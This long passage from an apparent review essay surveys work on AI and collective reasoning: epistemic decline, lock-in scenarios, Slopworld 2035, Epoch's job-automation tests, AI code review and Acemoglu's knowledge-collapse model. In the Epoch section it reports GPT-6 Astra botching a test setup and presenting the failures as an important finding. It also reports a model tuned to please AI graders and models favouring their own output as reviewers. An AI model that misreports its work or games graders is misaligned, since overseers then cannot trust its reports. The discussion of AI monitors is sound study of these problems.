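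*The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise warns that fact-checkers and peer reviewers can't match AI's speed or volume. But several of Forethought's own tools would be adaptations that run at machine speed. The slow steps would be the human ones, such as a platform deciding to install a tool, a court ruling on whether a bad rating is libel, and readers gradually learning which ratings to trust. Lukas Finnveden (2024) raised a related worry in *Project ideas* that AI might learn to help with a problem only after causing it, so he wanted people to speed up the helpful abilities.

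Forethought describes limits on how good or bad collective reasoning can get. Complexity and irreducible uncertainty set a ceiling, but it would be surprising if societies had already reached it. There is a floor because people aren't infinitely suggestible and can compare propaganda with what they see and what foreigners say. If a government announces record harvests, people can still see the empty shelves. AI could lower the floor by coming between people and these outside sources, though it is hard to see how it would hide shortages that people see for themselves.

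In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the dynamic may favour decline, though it says it hasn't explored this deeply. In its story of decline, employees drift into AI filter bubbles that resemble their colleagues' bubbles. Their institutions end up with a distorted picture without ever adopting a harmful tool, and regulators react too late. In its story of improvement, readers start to use provenance tracing and rhetoric highlighting by default, and politicians respond with subtler language. Readers are still better off, because provenance is hard to fake and overt manipulation no longer works. The footnote weakens the symmetry of Forethought's main argument. The speed of AI is a reason to expect runaway decline because adaptation is slow, but the case for a runaway renaissance depends mostly on whether the tools are good enough to favour readers over those who try to manipulate them.

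### Three routes to systemic decline

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI can cause systemic decline: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops between people and AI systems or among AI systems. Yang and colleagues think the three probably amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped exercising their own judgement may be easier to persuade of a false claim, and may then post it where a future model will learn it.

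Forethought also includes all three routes, and both groups think that AI could greatly improve collective reasoning and that people should act early. But Forethought thinks collective reasoning could either improve or decline if nobody acts, whereas Yang and colleagues write that the improvement "will not happen by default". Forethought's footnote on asymmetry is closer to Yang and colleagues' view than its main text is.

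They also emphasise different harms. Forethought gives the loss of critical thinking a single sentence, while Yang and colleagues make cognitive offloading one of their three main mechanisms and argue that AI enables it in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, gives a reason to think so. Earlier tools took over separate functions, such as memory or calculation, and people often responded by reorganising and specialising their mental work rather than simply getting worse at it. But generative AI also explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do.

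The evidence for lasting harm from offloading is still weak. In one well-known study, Gerlich found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on measures of critical thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the study was a snapshot and relied on self-reported AI use. Weaker thinkers may use AI more. The same review concludes that nobody has yet established that conversational AI causes sustained offloading, and calls for controlled studies that follow people over time.

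Forethought's worse world is mainly fragmented, with each person in a separate bubble. Yang and colleagues think feedback loops are already causing homogenisation and may later cause fragmentation. Forethought also worries that technological change could make the world too fast and complex to understand, which is not one of the three mechanisms in the larger paper. If Forethought is right, collective thinking could decline even if AI systems never manipulated anyone and people kept all their skills.

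Neither group treats the outcome as settled. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the larger paper, argues that AI development has hidden influences on people's ideas, which society then amplifies. It suggests that early intervention may be able to reverse the dangerous consequences.

### Slow institutions as a danger or a brake

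Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that AI's effects can arrive so quickly. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on those capabilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients won't benefit much sooner if clinical trials still take years. They reject the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They also reject the opposite approach of treating today's institutions as fixed and asking how to make the technology fit them.

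Forethought agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that institutions change slowly. Forethought sees this as a danger because it expects AI to transform people's information before institutions can respond. Kapoor and colleagues think slow institutional change also delays the transformation. They regard existing institutions as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform.

Which of them is right probably depends on the use. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients needs new rules, insurance and trained staff. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that adoption lags far behind invention wherever mistakes are dangerous. But a student can ask a chatbot for an essay, and a spammer can publish a thousand pages overnight, without anyone's permission. ChatGPT spread with very little institutional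 help. Most of Forethought's good tools, by contrast, need platforms, publishers or governments to adopt them.

So slow institutions might hold back the better world more than the worse one, at least at first. Their slowness would still offer some protection, because courts and ministries that adopt AI slowly have time to see what goes wrong elsewhere. Researchers could test the two views by measuring each year how long institutions take to correct important false claims. If the delay keeps growing, Forethought's worry about the speed of adaptation looks justified.

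Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If the gap lasts, Forethought's tools will arrive at different times. Software that traces a statistic to its source may soon work well, while software that can judge whether an education policy is wise may take much longer. Until then, voters would get excellent help with checking facts but little help with the questions they disagree about.

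Their article announces a new research organisation, so its theses express an outlook rather than findings, and it isn't mainly about public reasoning. Their recommendations are close to Forethought's. They want institutions to reform, and they say that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks and must become central.

### Rival worldviews that never converge

If the loops did prevail, society could end up permanently split into groups with different pictures of the world. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Ozzie Gooen (2025) describes how this might happen in a story he labels speculative fiction. The story assumes that AI systems broadly do what people want, so it doesn't depend on a malfunction.

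By 2028 in the story, Americans choose reasoning assistants that suit their politics. Supporters of Donald Trump's movement use DR-MAGA, the far left uses DR-JUSTICE, and people in the middle often use DR-INTELLECT. Some academics and hedge funds prefer DR-BAYSIAN, which is the most accurate but slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. Hardly anyone cares that it does best in evaluations, and DR-MAGA has become particularly good at making its users distrust DR-BAYSIAN.

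People then give their assistants money to bet against one another. DR-BAYSIAN wins at first, but its advantage fades. All the assistants come to agree about precise, near-term facts, because they would lose money otherwise. The less accurate ones develop worldviews that are very hard to test, or in which the lost bets don't matter. All of them might forecast next month's unemployment rate to within a tenth of a point and still disagree completely about whether fifty years of immigration had been good for the country.

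A race for the undecided follows, since money goes further on them than on firm believers. Once most people have settled on an assistant, they increasingly defer to it and let it manage their resources. The assistants trade with one another on their users' behalf, and the divisions become very stable. Short-term decisions in this world can be excellent because everyone has the near-term facts right, but the long-term disagreements never end.

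Permanent division is a much stronger claim than polarisation. Religious communities have kept their beliefs for centuries, but children leave, people marry outsiders, and dissenters such as Luther sometimes split a church. An AI assistant might prevent some of these breaks by answering each user's private doubts as they arise. Giving the assistant control of one's resources would matter even more, because it could go on acting on a worldview after the user had lost interest in it.

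The market has not developed as Gooen imagined. The most popular assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini, are general-purpose products, and this concentration makes homogenisation look like the more immediate risk. But people using the same assistant could still split into rival camps, because a sycophantic assistant could tell both a socialist and a nationalist that they were right. The two might share the assistant's blind spots and still see the world differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers a similar danger called "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people seeing only what matches their existing beliefs.

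Gooen leaves open how large an advantage honest AI systems will have in persuading people. Experiments on AI persuasion have begun to measure this in single conversations, but lock-in would depend on how large the advantage is over years, among people who chose their assistant because it agreed with them.

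## Slopworld 2035: decline through overuse of mediocre AI

In the Slopworld scenario, AI never becomes as good as human experts but ruins society because people use it as though it were. A pseudonymous writer published the scenario in 2025 as a short story, followed by a long commentary on the real events behind it. The scenario mainly depends on buyers overestimating AI systems, whereas Forethought's worse world depends on AI that can mislead whole populations, and Gooen's depends on assistants that people trust for decades.

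### The architecture firm

At the start of the story, a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99% of the architects and offers customers a chatbot instead. Thom Bradley, a property developer who hates modern architecture, uses the chatbot to design a small art deco apartment complex. When he asks for another window, a new 3D model appears with the window added, and he is delighted.

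The chatbot does much less than Thom thinks. A language model turns his requests into a form listing the building's dimensions and rooms, and ordinary software squeezes ready-made rooms together to fit. When he gets frustrated, underpaid workers in India secretly take over from the bot. The one remaining architect has very little time to swap in the cheapest similar-looking materials. Nobody thinks about the site or the climate, or tells Thom when his ideas are bad, which was a large part of the architects' job.

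The basement is in the wrong place for the area's pipes, and the design has no boiler room. The windows let in so much summer heat that residents pay huge bills for air conditioning. Poor ventilation causes black mould, and Thom's ornamental steps keep out wheelchairs. But Vastum charged so little that Thom still makes more money than he would have with real architects, even after paying for some of the repairs. Vastum loses money on the job, and its investors cover the loss because they hope it will dominate the market later.

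The story gives no figures, so suppose architects would have charged $300,000, Vastum charges $30,000, and Thom spends $100,000 on repairs. He saves $170,000. If the flaws cost the residents of 40 flats $1,000 per flat each year for 30 years, they lose $1.2 million in total. Hiring the architects would have been better for Thom only if lawsuits or lower rents made him bear more than about 14% of that loss. In the story he bears almost none of it, because the government has waived liability and every building rule except the one against collapse, and the housing crisis leaves tenants unable to bargain.

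Landlords were putting bad boilers into rented flats long before chatbots existed, so much of this problem has nothing to do with AI. But AI makes it easier to look competent. A detailed, handsome set of plans used to be some evidence that a trained person had thought about the building, because hardly anyone else could produce one. Once software can produce such plans for almost nothing, a buyer like Thom loses one of the few signs of quality he could recognise. Honest architects also can't match a price that investors are subsidising, and they may have left the profession by the time the mould appears.

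### From bad flats to nuclear war

In the story, Vastum replaces its architects under pressure from investors. In the late 2020s, bad decisions by the American government have brought the world economy close to collapse, and only enthusiasm for AI is holding it up. Investors and the government have spent enormous sums on the promise of superintelligence, but outside a few fields AI is improving only slowly. The companies need to show that AI can take over jobs, so they replace experts before AI can do the work. When the architects protest, people dismiss them as Luddites protecting their salaries. A blogger even shows that the average person prefers Vastum's designs.

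The companies then attack expertise. They control the main social networks and most of the news media, and politicians in both parties own their shares. Scientific journals accept AI-written papers and use AI to review them, which gives politicians an excuse to cut research grants. Schools replace teachers with AI tutors. People who used to read books read summaries and ask a chatbot what to think of them. AI eventually reaches human level, mostly because people have become less capable.

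The decline reinforces itself, because each expert who leaves makes it harder for the others to catch the AI's mistakes and means there is less good new work to train AI on. The systems start to deteriorate just as everyone comes to depend on them. Airports lay off 90% of air traffic controllers, and planes crash. Blackouts and shortages follow. Finally, an official rebuilds the nuclear warning system on a chatbot's advice. An AI code checker finds no errors, and the system does well in more than a million hours of simulations. Then it mistakes some escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

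The story's step from mouldy flats to plane crashes is the least convincing part of the chain. Mould does its damage slowly, and a tenant can't easily prove who caused it. A plane crash kills people suddenly, and investigators and insurers arrive within hours. Officials and companies in the story blame the disasters on diversity policies and Chinese saboteurs, but that excuse would probably stop working after a few crashes. If the mechanism is real, its damage should appear earlier and last longer where harm is gradual and hard to trace, such as in housing, routine research and policy advice.

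### Why its author doubts it

The author expects some of these things to happen but strongly doubts that the situation will get nearly as bad as in his story. That would require AI to be better than it was in 2025 and people to be much keener on it, he points out, and the investment might also run out. Above all, he expects that the public, which already distrusts technology companies, would force governments to regulate long before things got so bad. His story therefore also depends on a small group of very rich people having captured politics.

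He still finds it more plausible than the usual stories of a superintelligent AI taking over. His AI only has to fool people who are willing to be fooled, so it doesn't have to invent secret weapons or outwit everybody. It doesn't need bad intentions either, because a friendly and obedient system can do a terrible job. Better technology wouldn't necessarily remove the danger, because people would keep giving AI work it couldn't do if their confidence in it grew faster than its abilities.

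These are reasonable points, but they make only one part of the story more likely. Suppose the chain has six steps, from investment pressure to the failure of critical systems, and each has a 50% chance of happening if the previous one does. The whole chain then has a probability of about 1.6%, while the first three steps have a probability of 12.5%. The numbers are arbitrary, but a society could suffer a serious decline in its collective thinking without coming close to nuclear war, so the early steps deserve more attention than the ending.

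The commentary's evidence for those early steps is mostly news stories and anecdotes, and the author warns that a few articles don't prove a large problem. For example, his girlfriend is a freelance translator for a company that pays less for proofreading than for translating, and it has started sending her machine translations to "proofread". She finds them so bad that the job takes nearly as long as translating from scratch. The customer may not notice, because she makes up the difference in quality at her own expense. If enough translators got tired of this and left, customers would notice the problem only afterwards.

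### What 2026 has overtaken

The story assumes that AI improves only slowly outside fields with plenty of good training data and stays below expert level in almost every job worth having. That assumption now looks wrong. AI now solves mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, comes close to matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. The remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

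Progress has been fast even in architecture and design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI and paid professionals' work on real freelance projects, including architectural ones. When the test came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The rise took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic has since released better models, but on those figures a client who replaced the freelancer with Fable 5 would have got worse work on about five projects in six.

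Despite all this progress, people may still adopt AI faster than its competence justifies, as in the scenario, wherever they can't easily judge the work. Improvement can make judging harder. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models work through thousands of emails, transcripts and other files from long projects. Weaker models miss relevant files or produce something unusable. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but overlook details that a person would find only by combining several sources. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks.

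More errors can go unnoticed when an AI system improves. Suppose a weak system writes 100 reports, 30 of them flawed, and a manager who has learned to distrust it catches 27, so three get past her. A stronger system writes 100 reports with only 8 flawed, but the flaws are subtle and she checks less carefully, so she catches 2 and six get past her. Her company now acts on twice as many flawed reports, even though the system is much better.

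### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to find out whether AI can do its employees' jobs. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to this. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch graded the models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch scored each result against a rubric, a list of requirements that a human employee would also have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable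 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top with an average of 65%.

Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. The models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it.

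Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for anyone planning to use AI to check AI's work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the OpenAI model, makes the related complaint that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

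The test is small, and Epoch set the standard itself, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to a law firm or a hospital. The test also provides some evidence against Slopworld. Epoch's staff could see what was wrong with the work, and they didn't use it. When Fable 5.1 could make basic charts, usually at the first attempt, Epoch dropped that task from the test and started to automate it. This is how adoption should go, and it happened because the people deciding, unlike Thom Bradley, could recognize good work and would have been embarrassed by bad work.

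### Twice the code and less human review

Software companies have adopted AI faster than almost anyone, so they are a good place to look for a gap between output and value. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

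The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Because developers had started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare the change in each one's output with the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these understate an effect that grows with practice. AI probably caused a good part of the increase, but the exact share is unknown.

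Developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Spending on the company's main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the company turned to AI reviewers, whose coverage went from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were later 310. The number that received a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that went in without any human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

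None of this did visible damage. Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no data on outages, undiscovered defects or how hard the code would be to maintain, which is where one would expect problems if fewer people understood the code. They also didn't measure whether customers benefited from the extra features. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity much more than it raised software releases. Some of the missing releases may be waiting for people to test and approve them, so the gap doesn't prove that the extra code is worthless.

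Code made with AI also gets little review outside companies. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged pull requests made with AI. Those from people with little stake in the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas outsiders' changes took longer to merge when written without AI.

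Slopworld's mechanism should be less likely to work in software than in most fields, because programs can be tested and many faults show up quickly. The AI in these studies is also much better than Vastum's. Even so, within about a year people stopped looking closely at a large share of the work, without an attack on expertise or a corrupt government pushing them to. They had a numerical target and more code than they could read. Whether that was a mistake depends on how good the AI reviewers are, and research on that has only recently begun.

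### How capable AI could still end badly

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines a future with very capable AI rather than mediocre AI. He asks what could have gone wrong in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published on Windows on Theory in July 2026. Terrorists or hostile states might use AI for a catastrophic attack, humans might lose control of it, a few people might use it to seize power, or authoritarian countries might come to dominate democracies. But if things do go badly, he thinks the most likely story is a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine and no single one is to blame.

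In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and companies build fewer data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest clients. After a terrorist group uses AI in an attack, the American government panics and stops the public from using new models. The best AI is then available only to the companies that build it and to the security services. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

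Both stories can end in war, but in Slopworld people use bad AI for everything, while in Barak's example most people can't get good AI at all. He also worries that societies will hold AI back where it would help most, as in health care and self-driving cars, while rushing it into autonomous weapons. A public campaign that frightened hospitals away from AI might protect patients from products like Vastum's but also deny them a diagnosis that would have saved them. Neither Slopworld 2035 nor Barak predicts that the bad outcome will happen, and Barak thinks the coming decades will more likely than not be very good for humanity.

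He wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI so that they can keep up with governments and companies that use it. An AI monitor can read a huge number of documents in which an official has tried to hide something. He thinks AI systems can also monitor one another, because today's models tend to fail at their task and don't pursue a hidden plan together. This is somewhat reassuring for the software company with AI reviewers. But two models can miss the same fault without planning to, as the eleven analysts did when they all relied on one assistant. People would therefore still need to check a sample of the work themselves.

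Capable AI could help the residents of Thom's building in the same way. For a few dollars, an assistant with no connection to Vastum could check the plans and would probably find the problems with the windows and ventilation, as well as the missing boiler room. Thom might not want to ask, since he makes money either way. Tenants might ask, but in a housing crisis they may have nowhere else to live, even if they know about the mould. The assistant would do the most good if a building inspector used it, because an inspector could refuse the permit.

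## The Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI gives good advice, people know exactly how good it is, and each of them is right to use it. Their shared knowledge can still decay until the advice becomes useless. In Slopworld, by contrast, people ruin their society by trusting AI that is worse than they think.

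Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the paper proves only that knowledge collapses if certain assumptions hold. It contains no data to test those assumptions. Social media users soon spread a simplified version, that a Nobel laureate had proved AI will destroy human knowledge. The laureate is Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 prize in economics.

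### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works and which drugs act on it, and context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with the patient in front of her. An investor needs to know what a bond is and how soon he will want his money back. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has more of the other. They also assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, just as a complete list of symptoms doesn't help a doctor who has no idea what causes them.

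People gain both kinds of knowledge from the same effort. When a software engineer tracks down a rare bug, her main reward is that her own program works again. But she also learns something about tools that thousands of others use, and if she writes it up, she adds to the knowledge commons. Her contribution is too small to make a difference to her, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call this side effect an externality, and it leads people to put in less effort than would be best for everyone, even without AI.

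The AI in the model replaces only the part of the work that rewards her personally, by telling her how to fix her program. She then puts less effort into finding the answer herself and adds less to the commons. General knowledge encourages effort, because someone who understands a field gets more out of studying her own case. When general knowledge falls, people therefore put in less of the effort that would have restored it, and it falls further. Knowledge also goes out of date unless people renew it, because new diseases appear and new software replaces old.

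### The two equations

Time runs in periods, and a new cohort of people lives in each one. Everyone has to guess two numbers. One is the same for everybody and stands for the general state of the world, and the other stands for the person's own situation. A guess counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The model has four main quantities:

- X is the precision of general knowledge.
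- e is the effort that each person puts into learning.
- τ_A is the accuracy of the AI's advice about a person's own situation.
- I is how widely people pool general knowledge, meaning the number of people whose findings go into the same stock.

Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so quadrupling it halves the typical error. G(X) is the chance that a guess with precision X is right. It is 68% when X is 1 and 95% when X is 4.

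People choose their effort so that

Δ_X·G(X)·λ_I·g(σ⁻² + λ_I·e + τ_A) = e^(α−1)

The left side is what a person gains from a little more effort, and the right side is the cost of that effort. Δ_X is the extra value of getting both guesses right. G(X) appears because work on one's own case is wasted if the general guess is wrong. λ_I is the precision that a unit of effort adds. The brackets contain everything the person will know about her own situation: her initial knowledge (σ⁻²), what her effort adds (λ_I·e) and what the AI adds (τ_A). The function g is how much a little more precision raises her chance of being right, and it shrinks as precision grows. Better AI therefore reduces the gain from effort, while better general knowledge increases it. The exponent α sets how steeply the cost of effort rises.

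General knowledge then changes from one cohort to the next according to

X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λ_G·I·e))

The present cohort inherits knowledge X and adds I × λ_G × e to it, where I is the number of people pooling their findings, λ_G is how much a unit of effort reveals about the world, and e is each person's effort. The total is a precision, so one divided by it is the variance of the error. The world changes before the next cohort arrives, which adds Σ² to that variance. One divided by the new variance is X′, the knowledge the next cohort inherits. X′ can never exceed 1/Σ², however hard people work.

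The AI's accuracy appears in the effort condition but not in the law of motion, so AI harms general knowledge in this model only by reducing people's effort.

### A worked example

Acemoglu and colleagues did not fit the model to any real society. This example uses parameters that are not theirs, only to show how the equations behave: α = 1.2, Δ_X = 1, λ_I = 10, σ² = 1, Σ² = 0.1 and λ_G·I = 100. It also sets Δ_G = 0, so getting only the general guess right earns nothing.

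Without AI, each person puts in an effort of about 0.156. Together they add 15.6 to a knowledge stock of 6.9, bringing it to 22.5. One divided by 22.5 is 0.044, which changes in the world raise to 0.144. One divided by 0.144 is 6.9, so the stock returns to its starting level. People get both guesses right 88% of the time, and subtracting 0.09 for their effort leaves welfare at 0.79.

The long-run outcome depends on the AI's accuracy as follows:

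| AI accuracy τ_A | Effort e | General knowledge X | Success rate | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 6.9 | 88% | 0.79 |
| 1.6 | 0.035 | 4.4 | 88% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 3.2 | 86% | 0.85 |
| 2.4 | 0.002 | 1.4 | 72% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The best accuracy is about 1.6. At that accuracy, people succeed no more often than they did without AI. They benefit almost entirely by saving effort, since they do less than a quarter of the work. Beyond an accuracy of about 2.5, no positive stock of knowledge can sustain itself.

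Suppose AI with an accuracy of 3 suddenly arrives in the society that had none. Effort drops by 99%. The first cohort succeeds 95% of the time, because it has both excellent advice and the knowledge its predecessors built up. The next five cohorts succeed 91%, 87%, 84%, 80% and 77% of the time. The third cohort already makes worse decisions than people did before AI, but it saves so much effort that it is better off overall. The sixth cohort is the first to be worse off overall. The twentieth succeeds a little over half the time, and X keeps falling towards zero.

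A researcher who studied only the first cohort would correctly find that AI had improved decisions and saved a great deal of work. This is a reason to be cautious about any study of AI's benefits that lasts a few months, although the model doesn't specify how long a cohort lasts.

### How readily people stop making an effort

Whether knowledge collapses depends mostly on the *effort elasticity*, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for a little extra effort falls by 1%. In the model it equals 1/(α−1). An α of 1.2 gives an elasticity of 5, so if the reward halves, people cut their effort to about 3% of what it was. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that collapse is a stable trap only if the elasticity exceeds 4, meaning α is below 1.25.

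The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people choose with the effort required to keep X constant when X is close to zero. The required effort shrinks in proportion to X². The chosen effort shrinks in proportion to X raised to the power 1/(2(α−1)), and this exponent is 2.5 in the example. If X halves, the required effort falls to 25% of its former level, but the chosen effort falls to about 18%. People therefore make too little effort to keep X constant, so X drops again and the shortfall grows as a share of the required effort.

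When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, X settles at a high level if it starts above a threshold and falls to zero if it starts below. Better AI raises the threshold. In the example, the threshold is about 0.007 at an accuracy of 2 and 0.13 at an accuracy of 2.4, so the starting point hardly matters until AI gets close to the critical accuracy. Past that accuracy, X falls to zero wherever it starts. Just below the critical accuracy, more accurate AI can leave people knowing less about their own situations, because they cut their own effort by more than the AI makes up for.

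When the elasticity is below 4, any society that starts with some general knowledge keeps some. Setting α to 2 in the example gives an elasticity of 1. The AI with an accuracy of 3, which previously wiped out general knowledge, now lowers X only from 7.9 to 6.6, and the long-run success rate rises from 95% to 97%. Raising α also makes small efforts easier, so the elasticity doesn't explain the whole difference. A far more accurate AI would still do harm. With an accuracy of 10, X settles at 1.8 and people succeed 82% of the time.

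An elasticity of 4 is very high. Economists usually estimate the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay at below 1. The comparison isn't decisive, because learning is easier to skip than work, particularly when a chatbot's answer is already on the screen. Kallel and El Louadi note that the paper doesn't measure the elasticity, though its results depend on it, and they expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers could lose their licences or reputations, or be sued, so they won't abandon their training just because a machine gives good answers. The elasticity could be much higher in areas where people learn only to get a task done and nobody checks. A complete collapse therefore looks unlikely in most fields, but it's quite possible that people will have a smaller stock of knowledge than they otherwise would have had.

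Collapse also requires general knowledge to go out of date. If Σ² were zero, the law of motion would reduce to X′ = X + λ_G·I·e, and X could never fall. Geometry is close to this case, since results like Pythagoras's theorem don't go out of date. Knowledge about which antibiotics still work, or how the latest version of a programming tool behaves, decays much faster, so the model is more worrying for medicine and software than for mathematics.

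### Why welfare peaks and wider pooling helps

As AI becomes more accurate, each further improvement in its advice helps less because the advice was already good, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more because there is less left. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare therefore has a single peak, under a mild condition on how much people know about their own situation at the start. The peak can be at zero accuracy, so the model doesn't guarantee that even modestly accurate AI is better than no AI.

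This holds whether the elasticity is above or below 4, so AI that is too accurate could still harm a society in no danger of collapse. A planner choosing the accuracy would also keep it well below the critical accuracy, the point at which knowledge collapses. When people pool their knowledge very widely, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the critical accuracy, or 83% of it when α is 1.2.

Wider pooling, by contrast, always raises welfare when a positive stock of knowledge can survive. The same effort produces more general knowledge, which makes further effort more worthwhile. In the example, if ten times as many people pooled their findings, AI with an accuracy of 3 would no longer cause a collapse. X would settle at about 2.3, and people would succeed 83% of the time. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from Acemoglu's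 research centre, mentions public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as ways to pool knowledge.

Pooling has strongly diminishing returns, however, because the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of I. For α = 1.2, once pooling is already very wide, each tenfold increase in I raises the critical accuracy by about 0.9. If AI kept getting more accurate, people would have to keep widening the pool tenfold and would eventually run out of people to add. Pooling is a good policy in this model, but it delays the danger more than it removes it.

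### Limiting the accuracy of AI

Because too much accuracy causes the damage, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random noise to AI's advice to make it less accurate. In the example, the regulator would add noise with a variance of about 0.29 to lower accuracy from 3 to the best level of 1.6. Under the full policy, the regulator first suppresses the AI's advice completely, so that people go back to learning and rebuild the stock of general knowledge. Once the stock is above the threshold, the regulator allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that maximises welfare.

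The MIT Stone Center describes both phases as necessary in general, but according to the paper, the ban is unnecessary if the initial stock of knowledge is large enough. In the example, even the twentieth cohort after the arrival of AI could recover under the cap alone. The proof that the policy is optimal also uses only the long-run average of welfare, which a ban of any finite length does not reduce. In the example, however, the ban would leave the first cohort with a welfare of 0.79 instead of 0.95.

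The cap would mean giving some patients worse advice today to preserve medical knowledge for later patients. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone could enforce it. No company wants to make its product worse if its rivals don't, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in a limit. Regulators would also struggle to define accuracy because it has many dimensions. Kallel and El Louadi think that rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, would be more feasible, and that strengthening the institutions that pool and check human knowledge would be better still.

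In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer also favours institutions over caps. He argues that markets already reward advice about particular cases, which firms can price and sell, but neglect replication and public reasoning. He wants universities, public agencies and communities to reward people for verifying claims as well as for making new ones.

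A gentler idea is to have people write down their own answers before they see the AI's, as the council's analysts could have done. But people in the model already choose their effort before they receive the advice, and they make less effort because they know it is coming. This suggests that writing down an answer first would preserve knowledge only if something, such as a manager who reads the answers, gave people a reason to work on them properly.

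### AI that produces or pools general knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most vulnerable to evidence, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. AI's recent proofs of open problems in mathematics weaken the assumption further.

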